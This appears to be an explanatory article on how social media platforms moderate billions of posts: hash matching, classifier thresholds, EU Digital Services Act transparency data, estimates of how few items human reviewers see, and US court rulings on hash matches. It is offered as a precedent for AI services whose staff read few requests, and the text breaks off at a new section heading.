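# Social media content moderation as a precedent for reviewing a tiny share of an enormous volume

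## How platforms moderate billions of posts

Content moderation means finding and restricting user content that breaks a platform's rules or the law. On a social network, an *item* is any single thing the platform can act on: a post, comment, image, video, advertisement or whole account. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in October 2023 that people post billions of items there every day. Its thousands of reviewers cannot look at every item, so software checks everything, and people check what the software or other users send them.

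*Moderators* are employees or contractors who judge items against the platform's rules. An item is *processed* once any part of the moderation system has handled it, even if a filter only scored it and left it up. It is *seen* only when a moderator opens and judges it. *Coverage* is the share of items, or of views of items, that moderators have seen. A coverage figure means little without its denominator, since moderators may open most of what users complain about but only a tiny fraction of what users upload.

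Operators of AI services are in much the same position as social platforms. Their users send far more requests than any staff could read, so a machine handles every request and employees read almost none. Social platforms have worked under that constraint for years, and some of the results are public.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of something green and crumpled with the caption "fresh batch, message me". The platform forbids the sale of drugs but not vegetables, so its decision depends on which the photograph shows. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey from Facebook's AI group, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) print a picture of marijuana next to one of fried broccoli and ask the reader to guess which is which.

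Platforms receive too much material for moderators to examine each post before it appears, so posts normally go live at once and platforms take some down afterwards. Tarleton Gillespie (2018) calls this "publish-then-filter" in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*. Other users can see a post until the platform removes it. Automated checks shorten that time because they run as the post enters the network.

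One such check is *hash matching*, which recognises copies of a known item by comparing short digital fingerprints. Once moderators have judged a picture, the software can act on a million more copies without further human review. Near-copies are harder to handle correctly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it that includes a computer's menu bar, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. The matching has to be loose enough to catch the screenshot but strict enough to leave the accurate version up.

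The green photograph is new, so nothing matches, and the next step is a *classifier*, a model that gives an item a score predicting how likely it is to break a rule. Platforms run many of these, for nudity, hate speech, violence and so on. At Meta, a separate system uses the score to determine whether to delete the item, demote it (show it lower in feeds, so fewer people see it) or send it to a human team. The system removes an item or sends it to a moderator when the score is above a *threshold*, and there can be more than one threshold. In the process that Halevy and colleagues describe, the software may remove an item at once if its score is very high, while items that only look suspicious go to paid reviewers, and the platform may demote them in the meantime.

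The right threshold depends on which mistakes the platform would rather make. *Precision* is the share of removed items that broke the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught. A lower threshold usually catches more violations but also flags more innocent posts. Halevy and colleagues argue that the models should favour recall, because violating content left up can do severe harm, and that reviewers should then make the final decisions. This approach requires enough reviewers to handle the false alarms.

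*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight social networks reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. By the definitions above, 96 of every hundred items removed did break the rules, and the system caught 52 of every hundred that broke them. Recall is much harder to know than precision because it requires an estimate of the violations nobody caught. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for ordinary user content and 0.9996 for advertisements, and it is hard to believe that both figures measure the same thing.

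If the photograph scores low, it stays up and no moderator looks at it, as happens with nearly all items. It can still be reconsidered if a user complains about it, which is called a *user report* or flag, or if it becomes popular. Halevy and colleagues describe systems that reconsider a post once many people have engaged with it, partly because a widely read post can do more damage and partly because readers' reactions are evidence about it. They note that a post with 15 comments expressing disbelief after 1,000 impressions is more likely to be a hoax.

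Platforms measure the violations that moderation misses by *prevalence*, the share of content views that are views of rule-breaking items, which they estimate from a sample. Counting views gives more weight to a violation that ten million people saw than to one that ten people saw. The measure does not work for very rare and very serious violations, and Halevy and colleagues name child safety as an area where they cannot use it.

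If the photograph scores somewhere in the middle, or a user reports it, it joins a *review queue*, the ranked list of items waiting for a moderator. The ranking strongly affects which items a person ever sees. Meta's *How review teams work* describes a queue of posts for each reviewer, with harder cases going to teams that have the right language and subject knowledge, and the hardest going to specialists or the staff who write the rules. Claims of fact are handled differently. Halevy and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Facebook sent them to outside fact-checkers, and its software then applied a fact-checker's rating to identical posts. Platforms also train their classifiers on ordinary moderators' decisions, so those decisions affect how later posts are classified.

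Suppose the moderator decides that the picture shows marijuana and removes it. The uploader may have been selling broccoli instead, and can challenge the decision by filing an *appeal*. If the platform then changes its decision, this is called a *reversal*.

In the European Union, the *Digital Services Act* (DSA) requires large platforms to publish moderation data and hear appeals. Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, a user report that alleges illegal content is a *notice*. The platform must let the sender give reasons and the item's exact location, and must tell the sender what it decided. Users, including people whose notice the platform rejected, have at least six months to complain about a decision free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the responses to complaints, and the platform may not leave them to automation alone. A user who is still unhappy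 can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company.

### Who does the work

Gillespie divides the labour of moderation among three groups: an internal team, a much larger body of hired reviewers, and the users who flag content. The internal team, which can be very small, writes the rules and decides the cases that the others cannot. For *Commercial Content Moderation*, Sarah T. Roberts (2016) interviewed moderators at a large Silicon Valley firm she calls MegaTech, whose policy team had four or five people. Moderators could refer videos to this team when they thought the rules gave the wrong result, and the two groups met every week. One moderator repeatedly objected that the firm did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. He told Roberts that the policy team always heard him out but never changed the policy.

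Reviewers work through the queues, ranking below the policy team. Some are platform employees, but Gillespie writes that they more commonly work on contract through outside firms or pick up single tasks on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Roberts found that they work around the world, mostly for low pay and in secrecy, and often judge material meant for a culture other than their own. Meta's *Detecting violations* says the company has over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages.

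Users flag posts without pay. They are present wherever problems arise, and when a platform spreads to a new country, its users there already speak the language. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds *trusted flaggers*, organisations with expertise in illegal content whose notices platforms must handle first. Outside dispute bodies enter only at the end of the process and review only decisions that somebody has contested.

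### From forums to filters

Online moderation began in communities small enough for one person to read everything. *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* (Seering, 2020) opens with a bulletin board that launched in the San Francisco area in May 1978. Gillespie writes that members of early online communities knew the webmaster and one another, and could debate hard cases together. Facebook relied on Harvard student volunteers until the backlog of complaints reached tens of thousands, and it hired its first permanent moderator in late 2005. By 2009, 150 of its 850 employees worked on moderation. As the site kept growing, Facebook, like its rivals, began outsourcing the work. *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014) named paid moderation "commercial content moderation". Roberts's later chapter reports that on many sites, reviewers looked at an item only after a user had flagged it.

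Automation first changed how posts reached human reviewers, and only later who decided what to remove. In May 2016 TechCrunch reported that Facebook's software was now flagging more offensive photos than people were, though, as Gillespie points out, the software sent them to human reviewers rather than deleting them. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) called the role of technology the biggest change since the company began reviewing posts. By 2023 Meta said that in most categories its software found more than 90 percent of the content the company acted on before anyone reported it, and that most removals happened automatically. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to newer AI systems, with people still handling the most complex decisions and final appeals over disabled accounts.

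### What EU law makes platforms publish

Most of what the public knew about how platforms moderate posts used to come from information that companies chose to release. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made some disclosure mandatory through two duties, both of which produce figures that outsiders can use.

One is the transparency report. Most online services above a certain size must publish one every year, and platforms that the EU has designated as very large, the threshold being 45 million monthly users in the Union, must publish two. A report has to give, among other things:

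- the notices received, and what the platform did about them;
- the restrictions the platform imposed on its own initiative, by type of violation and by how it detected the item;
- the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools;
- the complaints from users, and how many decisions it reversed.

Very large platforms must also describe their moderation teams and the languages they cover. At first, report formats varied so widely that comparison was hard. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) describes the remedy: a common template from 1 July 2025 and fixed half-year periods, with reports due at the end of August and February. Platforms published the first reports under the new rules, covering the second half of 2025, in February 2026 and a second round in August.

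The other duty applies to individual decisions. Whenever a platform restricts an item or an account because it is illegal or against the rules, it must send the user a *statement of reasons* and file a copy, without personal data, in a public EU database. The statement records the kind of restriction, the ground for it, the facts behind it and any use of automation. Demotions also count as restrictions. Deceptive bulk advertising is exempt, so much spam removal need not appear in the database. The database opened in September 2023. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 367 active platforms had filed about 3.8 billion statements in the previous 180 days. These platforms include shops as well as social networks, and two of the three most reported violations concern products and consumer information. The eight social networks that Trujillo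 and colleagues examined filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

The database omits a lot by design. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it holds moderation decisions but not the items themselves, so a reader can count removals but cannot check whether any of them was right. Items that a filter scored and left up also don't generate a statement. Anyone who wants to calculate coverage as a share of all uploads has to find the total number of uploads elsewhere.

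Some platforms' database filings don't match their own reports. Because the reports share a template, Trujillo and colleagues could use a program to compare them with the database. The two should agree on how many restrictions a platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its rules. Facebook's figures roughly agree, with 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. LinkedIn reported 4 million but filed about 150,000. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported 30 million and filed 170,000. X reported 21 million and filed none.

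Platforms marked 43 percent of the statements in the database as fully automated decisions, but the absence of that mark is poor evidence that a moderator ever saw the item. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet they did not mark a single statement as fully automated. X marked practically all of its statements as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible because X made the decisions on the same day that users created the content.

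## Counting how many items a person sees

The EU database has no field that records whether a moderator opened an item, so working out how many items moderators see requires a separate count for each stage of the process. The table lists seven such counts, with TikTok's worldwide figures for April to June 2026 from allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

| Count | An item enters it when | TikTok videos, April–June 2026 |
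|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | a user posts it | over 42.2 billion |
| Scored | a filter gives it a score | – |
| Flagged | a filter or a user marks it as suspect | – |
| Queued | it joins the list for moderators | – |
| Opened | a moderator has it on screen | – |
| Decided | a person or a program settles what happens to it | 188.3 million removed |
| Re-checked | a person or a program judges it again, after an appeal or in an audit | about 6.3 million put back after appeals |

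The dashes mark stages for which the article has no figure. One missing figure is the number of videos opened, and without it nobody can work out coverage.

A filter can delete a video that never entered a review queue, and two moderators may open the same video, so the account should count distinct items and list repeat openings separately. It should also break down decisions by who made them and by outcome. TikTok's 188.3 million removals, for example, do not include videos that a moderator watched and left up.

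In company statements, "reviewed" can refer to almost any line of the table after the first. TikTok reported that 88.7% of the content users flag is "reviewed within 24 hours", according to Social Media Today. That could mean either that a moderator opened each post or that a classifier scored it again and closed the complaint. *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*, from the Pakistani news agency APP, reported that TikTok put back 8.8 million videos after "further review" for the first quarter of 2026, which again could mean review by a person or by a classifier.

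"Detected" also doesn't show whether a person saw the video. allAfrica reports in one paragraph that TikTok's automated systems detected 97.4% of violations, and in another that they detected and removed that share. When software finds a video, a person sees it only if a moderator makes the decision about it.

### How much 15,000 people could open

Even when a company does not publish how many items its moderators open, their working hours limit the number. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for April to June 2023. If each reviewer works 21 days a month, with six productive hours a day, and spends 30 seconds on an item (all three numbers are assumptions), one reviewer would open 720 items a day and 15,120 a month. All 15,000 would open about 227 million a month, which is 0.38%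 of the 60 billion posts, or one in 265.

The general formula is:

maximum coverage = (reviewers × days × hours per day × 3,600) ÷ (seconds per item × items uploaded)

Seconds per item is the hardest of these inputs to pin down, because a two-word comment and a ten-minute video each count as one item. With everything else held fixed, the ceiling moves like this:

| Seconds per item | Items opened a month | Share of 60 billion posts |
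|---|---|---|
| 10 | 680 million | 1.13% |
| 30 | 227 million | 0.38% |
| 60 | 113 million | 0.19% |
| 120 | 57 million | 0.09% |
| 300 | 23 million | 0.04% |

Even if reviewers spend only ten seconds on each post they open, almost 99 of every 100 posts go unopened. Facebook would need nearly four million reviewers to open every post and spend 30 seconds on each.

Actual coverage is probably well below the ceiling. Trujillo and colleagues note that Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, so some of those hours go to Instagram posts outside the 60 billion. Moderators also spend time on appeals and on items a colleague has already opened. But a moderator who opens a whole account may take in dozens of posts at a glance, which would raise coverage. The ten-second row partly accounts for this.

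Newer figures barely change the answer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter at "hundreds of billions" of pieces, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) used the same phrase. If Meta still has about 15,000 reviewers, they could open some 680 million items in a quarter at 30 seconds each. That is 0.34% of 200 billion, the lowest figure the phrase comfortably allows, and 0.14% of 500 billion. Meta also reported removing less than 1% of the content. If it removed even 0.5% of 200 billion items, that would be a billion, more than its reviewers could have opened.

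TikTok's figures give a minimum instead. Automation removed 183.3 million of the 188.3 million videos that TikTok took down in the second quarter of 2026, so people removed about 5 million. If a moderator opened each of those, people saw at least 0.012% of uploads, or about one video in 8,500. They saw more, since moderators also open videos that turn out to be fine.

Moderators see 0.38% of posts, and an algorithm chooses which ones. A random sample of that size, 227 million posts, would be plenty, since pollsters learn a good deal about a country from a few thousand people. Under *selective sampling*, as Lykouris and Weng call it, no person judges a post that the algorithm keeps out of the queue, so the platform never learns from a person whether the algorithm was right about it. Two platforms with the same coverage could therefore know very different amounts about the posts they leave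 up.

### Counting views instead of posts

Moderators who review the most-viewed posts cover a much larger share of views than of posts, because some posts reach far more people than others. Suppose a hypothetical platform has a million posts and 100 million views. A thousand of the posts get 40,000 views each, and the rest get about 60 each. If moderators review the thousand popular posts, they cover 0.1% of posts but 40% of views. If they review a thousand posts at random, they can expect to cover only about 0.1% of views.

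Real platforms give popular posts more review, since their systems check a post again once many people have engaged with it. How much this helps depends on how concentrated views are, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Meta reports that the twenty most viewed web domains together accounted for about 0.4% of views in Facebook's feed in the third quarter of 2025. This figure covers domains rather than posts, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a few popular posts account for most views.

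The count also depends on when moderators see a post. If the moderators on the invented platform reach each popular post after 30,000 of its 40,000 views, only 10% of all views come after a person has judged the post. The 40% figure measures how much of what users saw a moderator also saw at some point, while the 10% figure measures how much of it a moderator could have prevented. Lykouris and Weng include this delay in their model, where users view a post for a limited period and a harmful post keeps doing damage during that period until someone removes it. Trujillo and colleagues found that the median restriction Pinterest filed in the second half of 2025 took effect 372 days after the user had posted the item.

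A drawback of weighting by views is that it gives almost no weight to a file that only its owner opens, however serious the file's content is.

### Removals that no person reviewed

TikTok removed around 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today's account of the company's latest Digital Services Act (DSA) report. Automated systems made 94.1% of those removals without human review, so people were involved in about 6.1 million. The 94.1% is a share of removals, though readers could easily mistake it for coverage, the share of all items that were reviewed.

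The 94.1% is a share of removed items, so it leaves out items that moderators opened and left up, as well as rule-breaking items that the filters passed and nobody opened. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU. On the same assumptions as before, they could open about 339 million items in six months, 55 times the number of removals they took part in. They may have opened anywhere from 6 million items to a few hundred million, and the removal figures cannot narrow that range.

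The share can also change without any change in moderators' work. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items, 93.8% of them without prior human review. TikTok (2025) reported around 27.8 million removals for the previous half-year. The two totals count different things, so the increase doesn't show a fourfold rise in violations or enforcement. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the later total includes comments for the first time. It also covers breaches of TikTok's advertising and shop rules, whereas TikTok described the 27.8 million as breaches of its Community Guidelines. A platform that starts counting millions of spam comments, nearly all of which software deletes, will report a higher automated share even if its moderators open as many items as before.

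### How far to trust the labels

Each statement of reasons in the EU database has one field for how the platform detected the item and another for how it made the decision. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* shows one that TikTok filed for a video posted on 8 May 2026. TikTok answered "Yes" to automated detection and "Not Automated" for the decision, as one would expect if a filter flagged the video and a moderator judged it. If every platform filled in the two fields this way, a researcher could at least count the restrictions that people decided on.

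Platforms do not fill in the automation labels in the same way. Besides the missing labels from Facebook, Instagram and X, Trujillo and colleagues report labels from Pinterest that are just as hard to believe. Pinterest claimed in 99% of its statements that people had detected the item and that the decision was partly automated, but in its transparency report it attributed a very high share of actions to automation alone. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, which is fairly close to what it reported for actions taken on its own initiative.

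Labels can be wrong even when totals match. For YouTube advertising, the database lists 49.0 million actions and the report lists 48.3 million, but they differ widely on how many of those actions were automated.

Actions that follow a notice of illegal content ought to be easier to count, since each one starts with a message from outside. The two sources often disagree here too:

| Platform | Actions after ordinary notices, in the database | The same, in the platform's report |
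|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | none | 388,095 |

Arithmetic offers a partial check on the labels. Facebook and Instagram filed about 237 million statements in the half-year. Spending 30 seconds on each item would have taken about 2,600 full-time moderators. Meta has several times that number worldwide, so staffing alone does not rule out the labels. Meta's own account of its automation is better evidence against reading them as human review.

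Trujillo and colleagues caution that a mismatch might come from an error, a different way of counting, or two teams at the same company reading the rules differently. The data cannot show which source is closer to the truth, and an action missing from both would go undetected. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, studied 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the 2024 European elections and found that the reliability problems of the database's first months persisted a year after its launch. For an estimate of coverage, a count of moderators and a plausible time per item are safer inputs than the automation labels.

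### Whether a fingerprint match counts as looking

American courts have had to decide whether a company counts as having looked at a file if its employees have only looked at another copy. US law does not require companies to search their users' files for child sexual abuse material, but a company that finds some must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. Google sent 547,875 of these reports in 2020, according to the court opinion in *United States v. Johnson* (FindLaw).

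Google finds much of this material by hash matching against images that an employee or contractor has already classified as abuse. An employee sometimes opens the matching file before Google sends the report. The report can include whether anyone at the company viewed the file, which can determine whether the police need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, not by private companies. Without a warrant, the police may repeat a company's search but may not go beyond it.

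The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerned four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account. Google's software matched them in 2015 and reported them automatically, and nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. A San Diego officer opened them without a warrant, then used his descriptions of the images to get warrants for Wilson's email and home. The appeals court threw out the conviction. It reasoned that Google's report had given only a category for the files, while the officer was the first person to look at them and learned what they showed. The government had also not proved that the images Google's staff once viewed were exact duplicates of Wilson's. Even if they were, the court held, an employee's viewing of someone else's copy did not take away Wilson's privacy in his own.

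A California appeals court had reached the opposite result on the same four files a year earlier, and the federal appeals courts are also split. The Second Circuit (2024) and the Fourth Circuit (March 2026) agreed with the Ninth. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have held that the police need no warrant when the match is exact. The Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026, ruling that Google's automated match was itself a private search and that the government had learned nothing new by opening the file.

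The argument for that side comes from a 1984 Supreme Court case about a package that FedEx employees had opened before federal agents did. The agents needed no warrant because they could learn nothing the employees had not already learned. Similarly, if two files are identical and a trained person has examined one, opening the other arguably reveals nothing new. The argument is reasonable with respect to how reliable a match is, but weaker with respect to who has looked at the user's file, because everyone in these cases agrees that no employee had.

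It is even weaker when the match is inexact. In *United States v. Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, 31 July 2026), Google's software had flagged about 220 files in Stephen Johnson's online storage, and Google noted that no employee had viewed them. The software flags a video if any part matches a known one, and also catches slightly altered versions. The judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search. They left the question open and upheld the conviction on other grounds, partly because a magistrate judge had told the detective that he didn't need a warrant.

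The Ninth Circuit's approach is more useful for a coverage account. The image that an employee examined counts as opened. Each later match belongs on a separate line, because software copied the employee's decision. Otherwise a platform could claim that its staff had seen a million files after opening one, and a single wrong judgement would appear as a million human decisions. The distinction also has practical consequences, since by the time of the Wilson ruling the San Diego task force had begun to get a warrant whenever the company had not viewed the images.

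In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google had distinguished the files a person opened from those only its software had examined. Daigle Law Group's *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search* (2026) reports that the software matched 156 files in one account. A trained reviewer opened 31 of them, and the report to NCMEC identified which ones. An NCMEC employee then opened only those 31. Only software had examined the other 125, and a detective opened at least three of these without a warrant. The court ruled her search unconstitutional but upheld the conviction because the evidence behind the charges was found months later, after the defendant agreed to interviews and searches.

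## Deciding what the automated filter settles alone

Whatever American courts decide about hash matches, a match at least relies on a person's judgement of an earlier copy. A classifier settles posts that no person has judged in any copy. In both cases, the platform has to decide in advance how certain a match or classification must be before the software acts on it without human review.

### Copying one judgement onto many posts

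An exact fingerprint is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a file. Identical files always produce the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. False matches practically never happen, but anyone can get past the check by cropping the picture or saving it at lower quality.

A perceptual fingerprint depends on how the picture looks. To make a simple one, software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 digits. It then counts how many digits differ between two pictures. A resized copy might differ in two or three, while unrelated pictures typically differ in about half. The platform picks a maximum, say six, and treats any picture that differs in that many digits or fewer as a copy. A higher maximum catches more altered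 copies, but also more pictures that merely look alike. The software can hardly separate Meta's misleading public-health image from the accurate version, because the two changed words barely alter the brightness of any square.

Meta stores fingerprints in Media Matching Service banks, each tied to a rule or part of a rule. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes how the banks work. A moderator picks out an item that breaks a rule, and for some rules a second reviewer has to agree. Software converts the item to a fingerprint called a hash and adds it to the bank. It then compares posts with the bank and deletes any match, covers it with a warning screen or ignores it, depending on the bank's settings. An "ignore" bank holds harmless items that the filters would otherwise keep flagging. Meta can apply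 a bank to new uploads only, or also search through posts that have been up for years.

Companies also share fingerprints, which lets them pass on a judgement without the image itself. Meta takes part in the shared database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American civil liberties group, told the Board it was unclear whether Meta's own banks include fingerprints from that database. This matters because a wrong entry in a shared database can lead to removals at several companies, and a successful appeal at one may not correct the error at the others.

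Fingerprints can also save work before anyone has judged an item. If 3,000 near-copies of a meme are waiting for review, software can group them so that a moderator spends thirty seconds judging one and the decision covers the rest. The risk is that each picture in a group can closely resemble the next while the first and last are quite different. Captions are another problem, because one person may post a violent picture to praise the violence and another to condemn it.

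### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a killing by the police, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers kicking and beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Facebook's software removed it because it matched an image that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The comment had received three views and no complaints. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, this time under its rule against inciting violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

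Other users lost posts with the same cartoon. They appealed 215 of these removals and won 210. Each successful appeal restored a post but left the cartoon in the bank. According to the Oversight Board, the appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

Meta required two reviewers to agree for the type of bank involved, so either both made the same mistake or the check failed in some other way. The public also doesn't know how many posts the entry removed, because Meta calculated the number but barred the Board from publishing it. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU complained about roughly one in ten removals of ordinary posts. At that rate, 215 appeals would mean a little over 2,000 removals, though Colombian users may have appealed much more or less often.

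The Board asked Meta to recheck any banked item that users often appeal successfully, to set time limits for removing wrong entries, and to publish error rates for each rule. Meta accepted the first two requests in part in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (last updated in June 2023). Some of its teams already had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matches after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review them again, and Meta expected more teams to adopt it. It declined to publish the error rates, arguing that a later step may correct an earlier mistake, so the figures would give an incomplete picture. The cartoon case weakens that argument, because 210 corrections at a later step left the original mistake in place.

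A circuit breaker also depends on people appealing. Somebody whose two-year-old comment disappears may not notice, or not care enough to appeal, so a wrong entry that affects only such people could stay for years.

Matching fails in the opposite way when nobody has judged the image. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated picture of an Indian woman on Instagram that a user reported as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the user's appeal too. Meta removed the picture and added it to a matching bank only after the Oversight Board took the case.

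### Two thresholds

Platforms usually use two thresholds to turn a classifier's scores into decisions. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to moderators.

Raising the upper threshold reduces the number of innocent posts that the software deletes, but it gives moderators more to read, and harmful posts stay up while they wait for review. Lowering the lower threshold lets moderators catch some violations that the filter underrated, but they have to open many innocent posts to find each one, because violations get rarer as scores fall. Raising the lower threshold shortens the queue but leaves up more violations that no person ever judges.

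A little algebra shows where the thresholds should go. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks a rule, and assume that the classifier estimates it correctly and that moderators are always right. Let *w* be the cost of removing an innocent post, *m* the cost of leaving up a violation, and *r* the cost of one review. On average, removing the post costs (1 − *p*) × *w*, leaving it up costs *p* × *m*, and asking a moderator costs *r*. Review is the cheapest choice when *p* lies between these two values:

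lower threshold = *r* ÷ *m*

upper threshold = 1 − *r* ÷ *w*

If a review carries a loss of 1, a wrongful removal (*w*) a loss of 20 and a missed violation (*m*) a loss of 50, moderators should see every post whose estimated probability of violating the rules is between 0.02 and 0.95. If moderators become scarce and the loss per review rises to 4, the range shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.80, and software both deletes more innocent posts and lets more violations through. Thresholds that move with the length of the review queue, as in Lykouris and Weng's model, apply the same idea hour by hour. With no moderators, the two thresholds meet at *w* ÷ (*w* + *m*), or about 0.29.

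The harm done by a wrong decision differs from rule to rule. Leaving up an image of child abuse is so harmful that the lower threshold should be close to zero, while a platform that cares about political speech will treat deleting it as a serious harm. Classifiers also do better on some rules than others. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the results for the EU in the first half of 2025. The table covers ordinary posts, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings.

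| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,000 | 71% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

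Automation made 81% of removals across all rules, but 66% when spam is excluded. Its share is near the lowest for bullying and threats, probably because they depend on who is speaking to whom. "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat or part of a conversation about a board game.

Before launching a new tool, Facebook runs it without letting it act, logs what it would have done, and has reviewers check its accuracy on current posts. This is a sensible way to set an upper threshold, since the platform can lower the threshold until mistakes among the logged posts become too frequent. It helps little with the lower threshold, because the log contains only posts the tool would have acted on.

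### How a filter can be 99.95% accurate and miss nearly half

Accuracy is a misleading measure of the filter because most posts break no rule. Suppose that one million of one billion posts, or 0.1%, break a rule, and that the filter has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, the figures Facebook reported for late 2025.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filter removes it | 520,000 | about 21,700 |
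| Filter leaves it up | 480,000 | about 998,978,300 |

The filter's recall gives 520,000 correct removals. Dividing that by its precision of 0.96 gives about 541,700 removals in all, so about 21,700 were mistakes. The filter also missed 480,000 violating posts, so it was wrong about roughly 501,700 posts out of a billion. Its accuracy is therefore 0.9995, compared with 0.999 for a filter that never removed anything.

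The wrongful removals are 4% of all removals but only about one in 46,000 innocent posts, so a company can truthfully report a much higher or lower error rate depending on which denominator it uses.

To get this precision, a filter must very rarely delete an innocent post. A filter that judges 99% of violations and 99% of innocent posts correctly would catch 990,000 violations but delete almost ten million innocent posts, so its precision would be about 9%. Test results from a set that is half violations are therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a filter would make on a real platform.

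### What the platforms reported for late 2025

Under the EU's templates, large platforms are supposed to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation for each official language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered only seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead.

Companies can also calculate recall on very different sets of posts. The ideal set is a random sample of everything users upload. An easier one is the pile of posts that some filter or user has already flagged, but recall measured on that pile leaves out every violation that nobody flagged. The companies' figures contain a clue about which they used. If all three numbers come from the same set, they determine what share of it broke the rules:

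share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

This gives the expected 0.1% for the billion-post example. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
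| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

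TikTok most likely calculated its recall on videos that its systems or users had already picked out, since nobody believes that 96% of all TikTok videos break the rules. X and Pinterest probably did something similar, while Facebook and Instagram seem to have used a set much closer to the whole stream of posts. If so, Facebook's recall of 0.52 and TikTok's 0.938 measure different things and don't show that TikTok's filter is better. Facebook's recall may be lower partly because Facebook chose a harder test.

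YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content is harder to explain. Together with the accuracy of 0.9892, it fits a set in which about 1% of items break a rule and the filter catches almost none of them. In such a set, YouTube would get about the same accuracy by removing nothing. YouTube may have counted a violation as caught only if software removed it without any human involvement, but that is a guess.

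Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90, which is higher than the stated figure. Averaging across countries might explain the mismatch.

For the first half of 2025, Meta published a different indicator, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The combined rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%, German at 18.5% and Italian at 23.1%. Every language's rate is above the combined rate, which suggests that the combined rate includes many actions that Meta rarely reverses, such as closing fake accounts. Meta warns that a reversal doesn't always mean an error and that some errors aren't reversed, but a filter that looks 96% reliable overall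 may still be much less reliable for posts in Italian.

### Sending people the highest scores or the most doubtful ones

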